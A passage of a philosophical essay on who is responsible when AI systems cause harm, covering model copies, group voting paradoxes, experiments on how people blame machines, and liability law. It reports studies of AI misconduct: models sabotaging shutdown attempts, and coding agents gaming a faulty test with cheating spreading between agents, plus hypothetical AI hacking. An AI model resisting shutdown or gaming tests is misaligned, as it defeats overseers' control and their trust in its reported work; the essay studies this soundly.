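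The June update makes this harder. Beckmann and Butlin, in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), also take seriously the idea that a mind is a virtual entity of this kind, held together by the information a model carries forward as it produces each word. But *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that on their account a change of model breaks the entity, even if the conversation seems to continue. The updated model could use the old record to give the patient a fluent explanation, but this would be like a new doctor explaining a predecessor's notes.

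Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates, based on evidence that a model's character traits correspond to patterns in its internal activity. The first is a mind that lasts only as long as one persona is active, so a conversation in which the persona changes contains more than one mind. The second is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona, wherever that persona appears. The first view would excuse the March copy too easily. If an impatient message from the clinic had pushed it out of its careful persona for an hour, the patient would have to blame something that existed only for that hour, though we don't treat a person's moods as separate things to blame. The second view implies that the Vera who ignored her slide was also at work in thirty-nine other clinics. Beckmann and Butlin don't claim to settle which view is right.

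Others doubt that a character like Vera exists at all. Jonathan Birch argues that characters are projections in the user's mind, because several models may help produce one conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) describe his argument but disagree with it. Asking Vera wouldn't settle the question, because the way a model is encouraged to think of its identity can change both its behaviour and what it reports about itself (Douglas and colleagues, cited in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, 2026).

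The best candidate for blame is the March copy together with its notes and tools, since it weighed the slide against the queue and could have ordered another slide. The patient can blame it even though it has ended, as people blame the dead. But it can't explain itself or apologise, and giving it further moral capacities would not have changed that. To keep it answerable, someone would have had to save both the weights and the full record of its work, so that the clinic could restart it in July. The clinic could also start ten copies from the same record, all of which would remember ignoring the slide, and it is hard to say whether the patient would be owed one apology or one from each copy.

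### What a sanction has to reach

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identification links an AI's action to a human who may have to answer for it. Thick identification picks out the AI agent itself as something with stable and coherent goals. They think the law needs both, because careful users often can't predict or supervise what their agents do, and a sanction deters an agent only if it sets back that agent's own goals.

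They illustrate the second task with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this will never deter Betty. If instead both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the only way to deter either twin is to punish both.

Copies of a model could resemble either pair. If the March copy's only goal was to have the queue cleared, shutting it down did not set that goal back, because the next day's copy would carry on. Some evidence suggests that models can treat copies as a continuation of themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. The models may just have been following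 a familiar kind of story, but deterrence depends only on their behaviour.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company through which AI agents could hold money, so that a fine could still be collected after particular copies had gone. This is a good answer to where to aim an incentive, and they say it doesn't depend on AI systems being persons. But the patient still wouldn't know whom to blame. If the copies in all forty clinics shared a goal, penalising all of them might be the only effective deterrent. Most of them had nothing to do with her slide, though, and if they were full moral agents, penalising them all would be collective punishment.

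### Three voters and two questions

Even if every copy were a full moral agent that lasted as long as anyone needed it, there could still be a responsibility gap when several of them decided together. Suppose three agents judge each case at the clinic. The clinic gives a patient chemotherapy if her cells are malignant and she is strong enough for the treatment. The agents vote on these two questions at the same time, and the clinic follows the majority on each.

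| | Are the cells malignant? | Is she strong enough? | The agent's own view: should treatment begin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Both conditions pass, so treatment begins, although two of the three agents think it shouldn't. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. With a third condition, treatment could go ahead even if all three agents opposed it. If each agent rejected a different condition, every condition would still pass by two votes to one.

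The cells were harmless, so the treatment hurt the patient without any benefit. Agents 2 and 3 can say they were against it. Agent 1 was in favour, but it may have an excuse, such as misleading slides in its training, and in the version with three conditions nobody was in favour. No agent could have been sure of preventing the treatment either, since the other two could have outvoted it by voting yes on each question. If responsibility requires the power to guarantee a different outcome, nobody is responsible, a situation that writers on voting call a responsibility void.

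*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a less demanding test, used by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, under which a member is responsible if it failed to take the action that would have been most effective in preventing the outcome. In the clinic, if we assume that the other two agents are equally likely to vote yes or no on each question, the probability that treatment begins is 9/16 when an agent votes yes twice, 3/16 when it votes yes once, and 1/16 when it votes no twice. Voting no twice is therefore the most effective way to prevent treatment, and none of the three agents did so, so all of them are responsible on this test. But agent 2 thought that the cells were malignant and could have voted no twice only by lying, so the test fills the void by holding agents responsible for honest votes.

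Braham and van Hees also proved that, in settings like this one, a procedure that never leaves a void must either fragment responsibility, so that different members are responsible for different aspects of the outcome, or be a dictatorship, in which one member decides. Fragmentation would frustrate the patient. Agents 1 and 2 could explain why the panel thought she had cancer, and agents 1 and 3 why it thought she was strong enough, but in the version with three conditions no agent could defend the decision to treat her. Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte later worked out exactly when decision procedures in such settings leave voids.

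A dictatorship, in which one member decides for the group, provides someone to question but may make worse decisions. Christian List, interviewed in Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), describes a study by Nicholas Miller that combined students' answers to multiple-choice exams. An imaginary student who always gave the class's most common answer did much better than the average real student, because people's mistakes partly cancel out. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a clinic would probably lose less accuracy by letting one copy decide for all the copies than by letting one doctor decide for all the doctors.

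### Deciding in turn

The clinic could instead have the agents vote one after another, each knowing how the earlier ones voted. Jiang and Naumov (2025) show in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that the right order sometimes removes a gap without creating what they call diffusion, where several agents are responsible at once and can blame one another. They count an agent as responsible if it had an action that would have guaranteed a different outcome, whatever later agents did.

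If our three agents vote in order, the first question has already passed by agent 3's turn, and the second is tied at one vote each. Agent 3 can therefore stop the treatment by voting no on the second question, which makes it the only agent responsible. Yet agent 3 was the one that correctly saw no cancer, and it could have saved the patient only by lying about her strength.

This suggests that the definition doesn't capture blame. In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, an uncle braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop in time. Under the definition, the uncle is responsible for the collision because he could have prevented it by driving on, and the lorry driver isn't responsible. Most people would want to know why the lorry was following so closely before they blamed the uncle. Jiang and Naumov take the definition from Frankfurt's 1969 article, but Frankfurt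 stated the principle there to reject it, using the example of Jones and Black.

Taking turns doesn't always prevent a responsibility gap, even by this definition. In many US states, a death row prisoner can get clemency only if a board supports it and the governor then agrees. If the board refuses and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, nobody counts as responsible for the execution. The board couldn't have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused it, and the governor had no power to overrule the board.

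Higher-order responsibility deals with such cases. By supporting the petition, the board would have ensured that if the prisoner died, the governor was responsible. The board is therefore *second-order* responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. The same reasoning extends to longer chains, such as three factories on a river that decide in turn whether to dump their waste, when any one factory's waste would kill the fish. If only the last factory dumps, it is responsible in the ordinary way. If the second dumps, it is second-order responsible, and if the first does, it is third-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that when any number of agents act once each in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at some order no higher than the number of agents.

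The theorem gives clinics and companies a reason to ask, of any procedure, who could have made sure that someone would be responsible. In the clinic, this includes whoever chose the voting rule. But the original gap remains. The board has to answer for leaving nobody accountable, which is a different and perhaps lesser wrong than letting an innocent man die. Checking for gaps in advance is also hard. Deciding whether a sequential procedure can leave an ordinary gap is a Π₃-complete problem, for which computer scientists don't expect to find an efficient general method, and the problem becomes harder with each further order of responsibility.

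### When a swarm is an agent

If no member of the panel is to blame for the treatment, perhaps the panel itself is. Variengien (2026) argues in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency* that we should think of AI agents that act together as organisations, and that weights, running copies and personas are all the wrong units for them. List, who thinks companies can be agents in their own right, tells Franklin and Rachman that only "suitably organized" collectives meet his conditions for agency.

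The clinic's panel shows why a group's organisation matters. If it voted on all three questions in the table, it would conclude that the patient had cancer, that she was strong enough for treatment, and that it shouldn't treat her, even though the first two points were enough under its own rule. Nobody could reason with a group that held such inconsistent positions. If the panel votes only on the two conditions, its position is consistent and it can give its reasons, but it will sometimes do what most of its members think is wrong. Voting this way therefore gives the members excuses, but it also makes the panel a better candidate for blame.

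Under List's conditions, a swarm in which one agent keeps a common plan and assigns tasks to the others could well be a group agent. Agents that belong to different owners and only bargain with one another are more like pedestrians on a street, whom List doesn't count as a group agent. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects agents to do a great deal of business in this second way, and asks whether someone harmed by the outcome could reach anyone with the authority to put it right. Even a well-organised swarm of moral agents might not itself be a *moral* agent. When one member objects that a plan will hurt someone, the swarm responds to that reason only if the objection can change the plan.

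List compares the choice about AI to the one societies made about companies. When we can't trace a company's harm to any individual, we can treat it like an avalanche, for which no one is liable, or find a way to hold the company itself liable. He notes that a company can lose its assets, but leaves open what the equivalent would be for AI.

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that AI never raised a separate problem of responsibility. If we think about responsibility individually, the gap is the familiar problem of many hands, and if we don't, we must accept that collectives can be responsible. This is right about much of the debate, including Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's car crash, in which every company and agency played some part. But it doesn't seem to cover cases that involve only one human and no obvious collective. For example, a programmer working alone could train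 a machine with great care on data she collected herself, and it could still cause a harm that she had no way to foresee.

### Cheating that spreads

AI agents can also make one another behave worse without forming a group agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

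Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Other models were also susceptible, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

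Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the round after the first cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. But on the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

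If these agents had been full moral agents, many of them would have been to blame, and there would have been no responsibility gap. "Everyone else was doing it" is a poor excuse for an adult who has read the rule, and Claude's reports show that an honest alternative was available. The "accepted" label is a slightly better excuse. Agents often mentioned it in their written reasoning as a sign that cheating was allowed, and a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. But permission doesn't explain all the cheating, because when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record also showed agents how to pass the test, but learning a method from a colleague doesn't excuse using it. Whoever designed a check that accepted forbidden work would also bear some of the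 blame.

The results also bear on which entity to blame. The same weights rarely cheated alone and nearly always cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, so blaming the weights would overlook most of what made the difference. The tendency to cheat persisted within the same conversation. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat got a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those who hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. These results fit Chalmers's view of what the agent is better than they fit the idea that the agent continues through its notes.

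Shutting down the first cheater would have helped little, because its code would still be in the record. Warnings from honest teammates did more. In one experiment without labels, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when one teammate posted a warning, and 2 when two did. Warnings were much less effective once the check had accepted the cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so agents may influence one another less in other work. But where a warning would have prevented most of the cheating, an honest agent that saw the cheat and kept quiet would also be partly responsible.

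## How people and the law place blame today

The agents in Vaid's experiments were not full moral agents, and neither is any lung system a clinic can buy today. People still blame machines, and courts must decide who pays for the harm whether or not philosophers agree on what a moral agent is.

### The retribution gap

John Danaher introduced the term "retribution gap" in 2016. He started from the usual argument that machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible, and added the psychological claim that when an agent causes harm, people want to find and punish somebody who deserves blame. If nobody deserves blame, this desire has no proper target. Unlike a responsibility gap, which depends on what people deserve, a retribution gap also depends on this desire, so it would close if people stopped wanting to punish anyone for what machines do.

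Danaher saw several dangers in retribution gaps. Angry people might punish a programmer or an officer who had taken every precaution. Companies might steer the anger towards their machines. If the law repeatedly failed to punish anyone, people might lose trust in it. The gaps could also help those who oppose retributive punishment altogether, though not everyone would call that a danger.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested the psychological claim on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, using Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs soldiers who are giving themselves up. Each participant read that the pilot was either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI that could make its own decisions. They then rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible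 the pilot and the general were, on seven-point scales.

Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the human pilot more responsible than the machine, by 0.62 standard deviations in the US, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. But they did not find it absurd to hold the machine morally responsible, although Sparrow had expected them to. Its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the US and Germany, and not clearly different from the midpoint in Japan. Participants also held the general more responsible when he sent the machine instead of the human pilot, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. The average responsibility rating for pilot and general together was much the same whether the pilot was human or machine.

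This last result fits Danaher's claim, since people seemed to look for the same amount of responsibility in both cases and to move some of it to the general when the pilot was a machine. But Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, not punishment, so we can't tell whether anyone wanted the general or the machine to suffer. They also write that people partly excuse commanders who work with machines, but their own figures contradict this. Whether the participants were unfair to the general depends on the earlier dispute about commanders. If Himmelreich is right that the general controls the risk by deciding whether to send the weapon, the participants may have been right about the general and wrong only about the machine.

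### Whether people mean it

These participants may not have been speaking literally. Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested this possibility in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. They told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who spreads a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that made its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. The outcome also varied, with either a dry season making many people ill or heavy rain washing the danger away.

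Blame depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on what type of agent Jarvis was. Knowledge accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, and the type of agent for about 4 per cent. Participants also rated four descriptions of Jarvis's state of mind: that Jarvis knew, "knew" in quotation marks, had information or was aware. If they had been speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred the weaker descriptions, but they didn't. They seem to have meant their descriptions literally, though they could still have been wrong about what a robot is capable of.

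Oddly, the robot that knew about the pollution got less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there is real harm, people look beyond the machine for a human who is really responsible. The difference was only just statistically significant, so the experiment needs repeating.

The word "blame" may also be too broad to capture the different kinds of responsibility people assign. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked about eight kinds in two experiments with about 200 people each. Participants read bail cases based on records from Florida, in which either a human judge or an AI program advised on bail (in the first experiment) or decided it (in the second). They thought the humans had more authority, more of the necessary skills and a greater duty to ensure the task was done. They assigned humans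 and programs similar amounts of blame and liability, and less of these than of the other kinds of responsibility.

Participants gave answerability the highest ratings. They thought that whoever decided on bail should justify the decision, and in the second experiment they expected this of the program as much as of the judge. They may have meant only that courts shouldn't use a program whose decisions nobody can explain, so this doesn't show that they thought the program could owe anyone reasons.

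People can hold a machine responsible even when they consider it a mere tool. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared a car warning system that used AI with a mechanical one. Participants considered both to be tools, but they divided responsibility between driver and system only when the system used AI.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) provides perhaps the clearest evidence that how much people blame something can differ from how blameworthy it is. In one study, 163 people read about an AI that had put the wrong people first in the queue for a vaccine or had censored important news. For some of them, Joo described the AI as a tall man of thirty who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. This raised the AI's average fault rating from 2.4 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale, though none of these details would help a program understand why doctors on the wards should get a vaccine before administrators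 who work from home.

How much people blame a machine also depends on how researchers ask. In another of Joo's studies, 180 people read about real incidents, such as a photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They gave the AI 8 per cent, the programmer 40 and the company 35. According to *Road rage against the machine*, recent studies suggest that people blame intelligent machines more than humans for identical harm, which is the reverse of what Kneer and Christen found. There is probably no single level of blame that people assign to machines, but many people will blame them.

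These results are not enough to show that machines are already responsible, even if responsibility consists of our reactive attitudes. Those attitudes must still be fitting, and none of these experiments tested whether the machine could understand the blame.

### Who gave the order

Most of these scenarios involve imaginary robots. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a scenario closer to today's AI agents. Participants from the UK and US read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts, and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. Carro and Lagnado varied who chose the goal and who chose hacking as the means, and in some versions they swapped the roles of the human and the AI.

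| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack the accounts, and it does | 47 | 87 |
| The human tells the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides for itself to seek money and power, and hacks | 73 | 49 |
| The AI tells the human to hack the accounts, and the human does | 57 | 87 |
| The AI tells the human to make money, and the human chooses to hack | 26 | 94 |

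Participants blamed an AI much more for hacking when it chose to hack than when it followed an order. Following an order hardly excused a human, presumably because a human can refuse. Participants seem to have seen the AI as a being that can make bad choices but can't be expected to disobey. Many of us see children in a similar way, and this view puts the AI somewhere in Sparrow's middle range.

Surprisingly, participants blamed an AI that invented its own criminal project (third row) no more than one that chose a criminal way to carry out an innocent request. They also blamed the human no less when the AI invented the project, giving the human a rating of about 49 even though the human had asked for nothing harmful.

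Carro and Lagnado then added the developer, who had either ignored the results of safety tests or never run them. People judged the developer to be an important cause of the losses. This lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, the user's blame was 28 with this description and 50 without it, though the user had done the same thing in both cases. The two figures come from separate groups of participants, so part of the difference may have other causes. But it suggests that people divide blame among those involved, even when nobody asks them to make the shares add up. It also suggests that a company could make its customers look less guilty just by describing the system in more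 detail.

When a chatbot manipulates its own user, people seem to mainly blame the company. In one scenario in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a chatbot claimed an authority it didn't have, and 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user.

### Machines as scapegoats

People are more willing to share blame with a machine when they would otherwise bear it themselves. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, ran three studies with a total of 1,259 participants. In the first, 391 Americans imagined that a self-driving Tesla had hit a pedestrian after its owner chose the "Assertive" driving mode. On a scale from −50 (very bad) to 50 (very good), participants who imagined being the owner rated themselves −32.6 on average, while those who imagined an owner called Alex rated him or her −36.0. Participants also attributed slightly more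 of a mind to the car when they imagined it was their own.

In the second study, a person dividing $10 with a stranger consulted Delphi, an AI system that gives moral advice, and then kept $8. When Delphi had rated this split ethical, participants judged themselves more leniently (−11.6) than someone else (−20.8). When it had rated the split unethical, they judged themselves more harshly (−18.2) than someone else (−12.9). In the third study, participants favoured members of their own gender who kept the $8, but only when Delphi had rated the split ethical.

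The key effects in the last two studies were small, explaining about 1 per cent of the variation. Dong and Bocian also did not test a human adviser, and people may well use a friend's bad advice in the same way. Still, the result is relevant to the doctor in the lung case, who may sincerely believe that the system was to blame for the false diagnosis but is not the best judge of that.

Companies have the same motive and more influence over how people see the machine. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, note that technology companies often write about their AI as an agent, as when Google wrote on a blog that Gemini can "understand" code. Joo found some evidence that this could reduce the responsibility people assign to the company. In a third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos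 to a small child. When Joo called the AI Tony, gave it a guitar and described it as able to make intentional decisions, its share of the responsibility rose from 5.8 to 10.2 per cent, and the company's fell from 29.5 to 23.2.

This is weak evidence of scapegoating. Both changes were only just significant, on a lenient test, and because the shares had to add up to 100, any responsibility added to Tony's share had to come out of someone else's. When participants in the vaccine study could blame everyone as much as they liked, they blamed the company no less. The company that employed Tony still got more than twice as much of the responsibility as Tony did.

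### The moral crumple zone

Blaming the machine can let humans escape blame, but people can also make the opposite mistake and blame the nearest human for what a whole system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this human a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

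One of Elish's examples is the 2009 Air France crash in the Atlantic, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the plane. They made serious errors, but they had to take over in a few confusing seconds, and years of automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

In a more recent case, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The car's software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the emergency braking that came with the car. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking away from the road, and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was at fault, but the example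 still holds, because people in a crumple zone have often done something wrong, and that makes it easy to blame them for everyone else's share as well.

Sometimes the victim ends up with a share of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each considered two of four accidents. In one of the four, an AI system deleted data from a server whose manager had ignored advice to keep backups. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36 per cent of them gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault in law, and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

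One juror first gave the victim 10 per cent of the blame, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. When the AI was no longer included, the juror gave the victim 25 per cent, the company 30 and the user 45. The company's share fell even though the AI was its own product. In many courts, a victim's compensation shrinks in proportion to the victim's own fault. A victim who had lost $100,000 could then recover $75,000, rather than the $90,000 due if the company had taken over the AI's share.

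The victim's or user's share rose in 73 per cent of the cases in which a juror had first blamed the AI. Much of this rise is arithmetic, because the three remaining shares must add up to 100 without the AI's. But in 27 per cent of cases, the victim or the user took on more than a proportional part of the AI's share. The jurors read short descriptions and heard no arguments from lawyers, so real verdicts might differ. Still, the experiment shows why the law needs a rule about who takes over a machine's share.

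### Why liability needs no moral agent

Such a rule is possible because anyone with legal standing and enough money can pay for a harm. The law already has several ways of deciding who must pay. The table applies them to the case of the patient whose slide the lung system misread because of a flaw that neither the system nor its builders could have discovered.

| Basis of liability | What the patient must show | Who would pay her |
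|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care | Probably nobody |
| Vicarious liability | An employee wrongfully harmed her while doing the job | The clinic, but only if the law treats software like staff |
| Product liability | The product was defective and harmed her | The maker, unless the law excuses undiscoverable defects |
| Strict liability for an activity | The activity harmed her | Whoever the law makes answer for the activity |

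Negligence requires somebody to have been at fault, so it leaves the patient in roughly the same position as the moral argument did. The other three don't require the person who pays to have done anything wrong. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's entire share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues describe the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer, and the court added the two together.

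Courts could plausibly apply this rule to software, because they usually judge an employee's carelessness by what a reasonable person would have done and don't need to know what the employee felt. They could compare the lung system's report with that of a reasonable pathologist, who would have called the slide healthy. Nguyen and colleagues add that such a rule would give companies less reason to replace staff with AI just to escape liability.

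The classic argument for making manufacturers pay for injuries even when they are not at fault comes from a 1944 case about an exploding bottle of Coca-Cola. Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court argued that the manufacturer could insure against such injuries and spread the cost among all its customers, while the injured person might face ruin. His argument doesn't depend on whether the bottle is an agent or whether the manufacturer deserves to suffer.

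Employers also pay for the wrongs of human employees, who are full moral agents. A company can therefore be liable for harm whether or not a moral agent caused it. If the lung system became a full moral agent, the clinic could still be liable for the harm it caused.

### The law in December 2026

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. When Moffatt sought the money, the airline denied that it was liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it ordered Air Canada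 to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, for failing to take reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case was easy. The correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's own website, so there was no responsibility gap. But the case shows how a company could gain from calling its software an agent. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still make the better arguments that they took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and responsibility gaps depend on those arguments.

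The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier for people to sue over AI by giving them access to evidence and, in some cases, by letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. It would have helped victims who couldn't prove that someone was at fault, but not those harmed when nobody was at fault.

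The EU's new Product Liability Directive will do more for them. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and doesn't require the injured person to prove fault. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after release, the feature that worried Matthias. If several businesses are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. However, unless a member state removes this defence, makers can still escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, so the patient with the misread slide could lose.

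No US jurisdiction has adopted strict liability specifically for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues. In some discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability between developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault. Nguyen and colleagues want careless deployers and users of generative AI to be jointly liable, so that a victim could collect full damages from the deployer if the user had no money. Joint liability would not help when jurors move the AI's share of the blame to the victim alone, as they did in 24 per cent of the cases in which they had blamed the AI.

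Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that important gaps remain in legal liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would address this by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Its effect would depend largely on how courts interpreted "unintended". If the term included actions that no careful developer could have prevented, a bank that lost money to an agent's hacking could recover it from the developer without proving carelessness. If courts still required fault, the clause would add little in the hardest cases.

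### Whether an AI should be a legal person

All these rules place liability on people or companies. The alternative is to make the AI itself a legal person, as the law does with companies. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have ruled this out in laws that also deny personhood to animals and features of the environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient, though a legislature can't settle whether a machine feels anything.

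Under Christian List's rule for high-stakes decisions, either an AI system must itself be fit to be held responsible, which today's systems aren't, or somebody must take on liability for it beforehand. Accepting liability this way is like signing the blank check that Champagne and Tonkens want officers to sign, but it works better because it concerns money, and insurers already agree to pay for harm that isn't their fault. As Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object, the rule would not make a machine safer, but it would ensure that a patient knew in advance whom to sue if something went wrong.

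Joel Leibo and colleagues make a practical case for legal personhood in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies grant to solve particular problems, so nobody has to find out first whether an AI is conscious. A society can also grant only some of these rights and duties, so an AI might be able to sign contracts and pay damages without having a right to vote or to go on existing. Maritime law provides a precedent by letting people bring a claim against a ship and have a court seize it, which is useful when the owner is in another country.

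Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject legal personality for AI, though they also think it too simple to call AI a mere tool. According to Legal Theory Blog's summary of their paper, *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), they hold that liability must ultimately rest with human beings or existing kinds of legal person. They think the appropriate rule depends on how transparent, predictable and closely supervised the system is. They would apply ordinary fault-based liability to some systems and strict liability to others, and have regulators prohibit some uses altogether.

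Allen and Gamper have the stronger argument when a known person or company is behind the machine. A ship has value that a court can seize, but an AI agent may own nothing, and a company could place its most dangerous agents in legal persons that have no money. Legislators could prevent this by requiring each agent to hold enough capital or insurance. But they could just as easily require the company to carry the insurance, and then making the agent a legal person would give the victim nothing more.

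The practical case for legal personhood is stronger for agents that nobody can trace to an owner. If the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun had never come forward, Scott Shambaugh would have had nobody to sue. Had the agent been a legal person with its own money, he could have sued it instead. But an operator who wants to stay hidden is unlikely to register and fund an agent, so legal personhood would help only if websites and payment services refused unregistered agents.

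### What a court can give the patient

A legislature can completely close a gap in liability with any scheme that names someone who must pay and makes sure that they can. A compensation fund would work as well as a company, because the money would be worth the same to the patient either way.

Courts can provide part of what answerability requires. They can make a company hand over its records and its engineers testify, so the patient may learn why the clinic bought the system and what its builders knew about false alarms. But a court can't obtain an explanation that nobody has, and it can't turn the system's output into a justification if the system has no grasp of reasons.

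Accountability is even harder. A court can fine a company that took every care, and the fine may make other companies more cautious. But it can't make the company deserve resentment, just as signing a blank check doesn't make the officer deserve blame. A court that finds a company negligent does blame it publicly, but the blame is fair only because the company was careless. In some countries a judge can also order a defendant to apologise, but a court-ordered apology from a clinic that did nothing wrong might annoy the patient more than it consoled her.

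A law also cannot make conduct attributable to a machine. Making the lung system a legal person would not improve its understanding of cancer patients.

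## Whether such a machine should be built

Only its builders could give the lung system that understanding. If they succeeded, the patient would have someone to blame, but the clinic might also have a worker it could mistreat. Engineers would need a good reason to build a full moral agent, even if they knew how.

### Sparrow's paradox

Sparrow raises this problem for weapons. In his view, machines that could suffer enough for us to punish them would be full "moral persons", and we would have responsibilities towards them. A robot that we could punish for a massacre would be a soldier, and a missile that destroyed it would kill someone. An army therefore could not have a weapon that was responsible for its crimes and could also be destroyed without killing anyone.

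The paradox removes only one reason for using such weapons, sparing soldiers' lives. The weapons could still react faster than human pilots and work without a radio link, and an army might accept the deaths of artificial soldiers for these advantages, as it accepts the deaths of human ones. Those deaths might also be less serious if the army could restart a destroyed robot from that morning's copy, since the robot would perhaps lose only that day's memories.

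### Why nobody should build it for war

Zárdai (2023) argues in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* that armies should not let machines decide whom to kill, whether or not the machines have human-like capacities.

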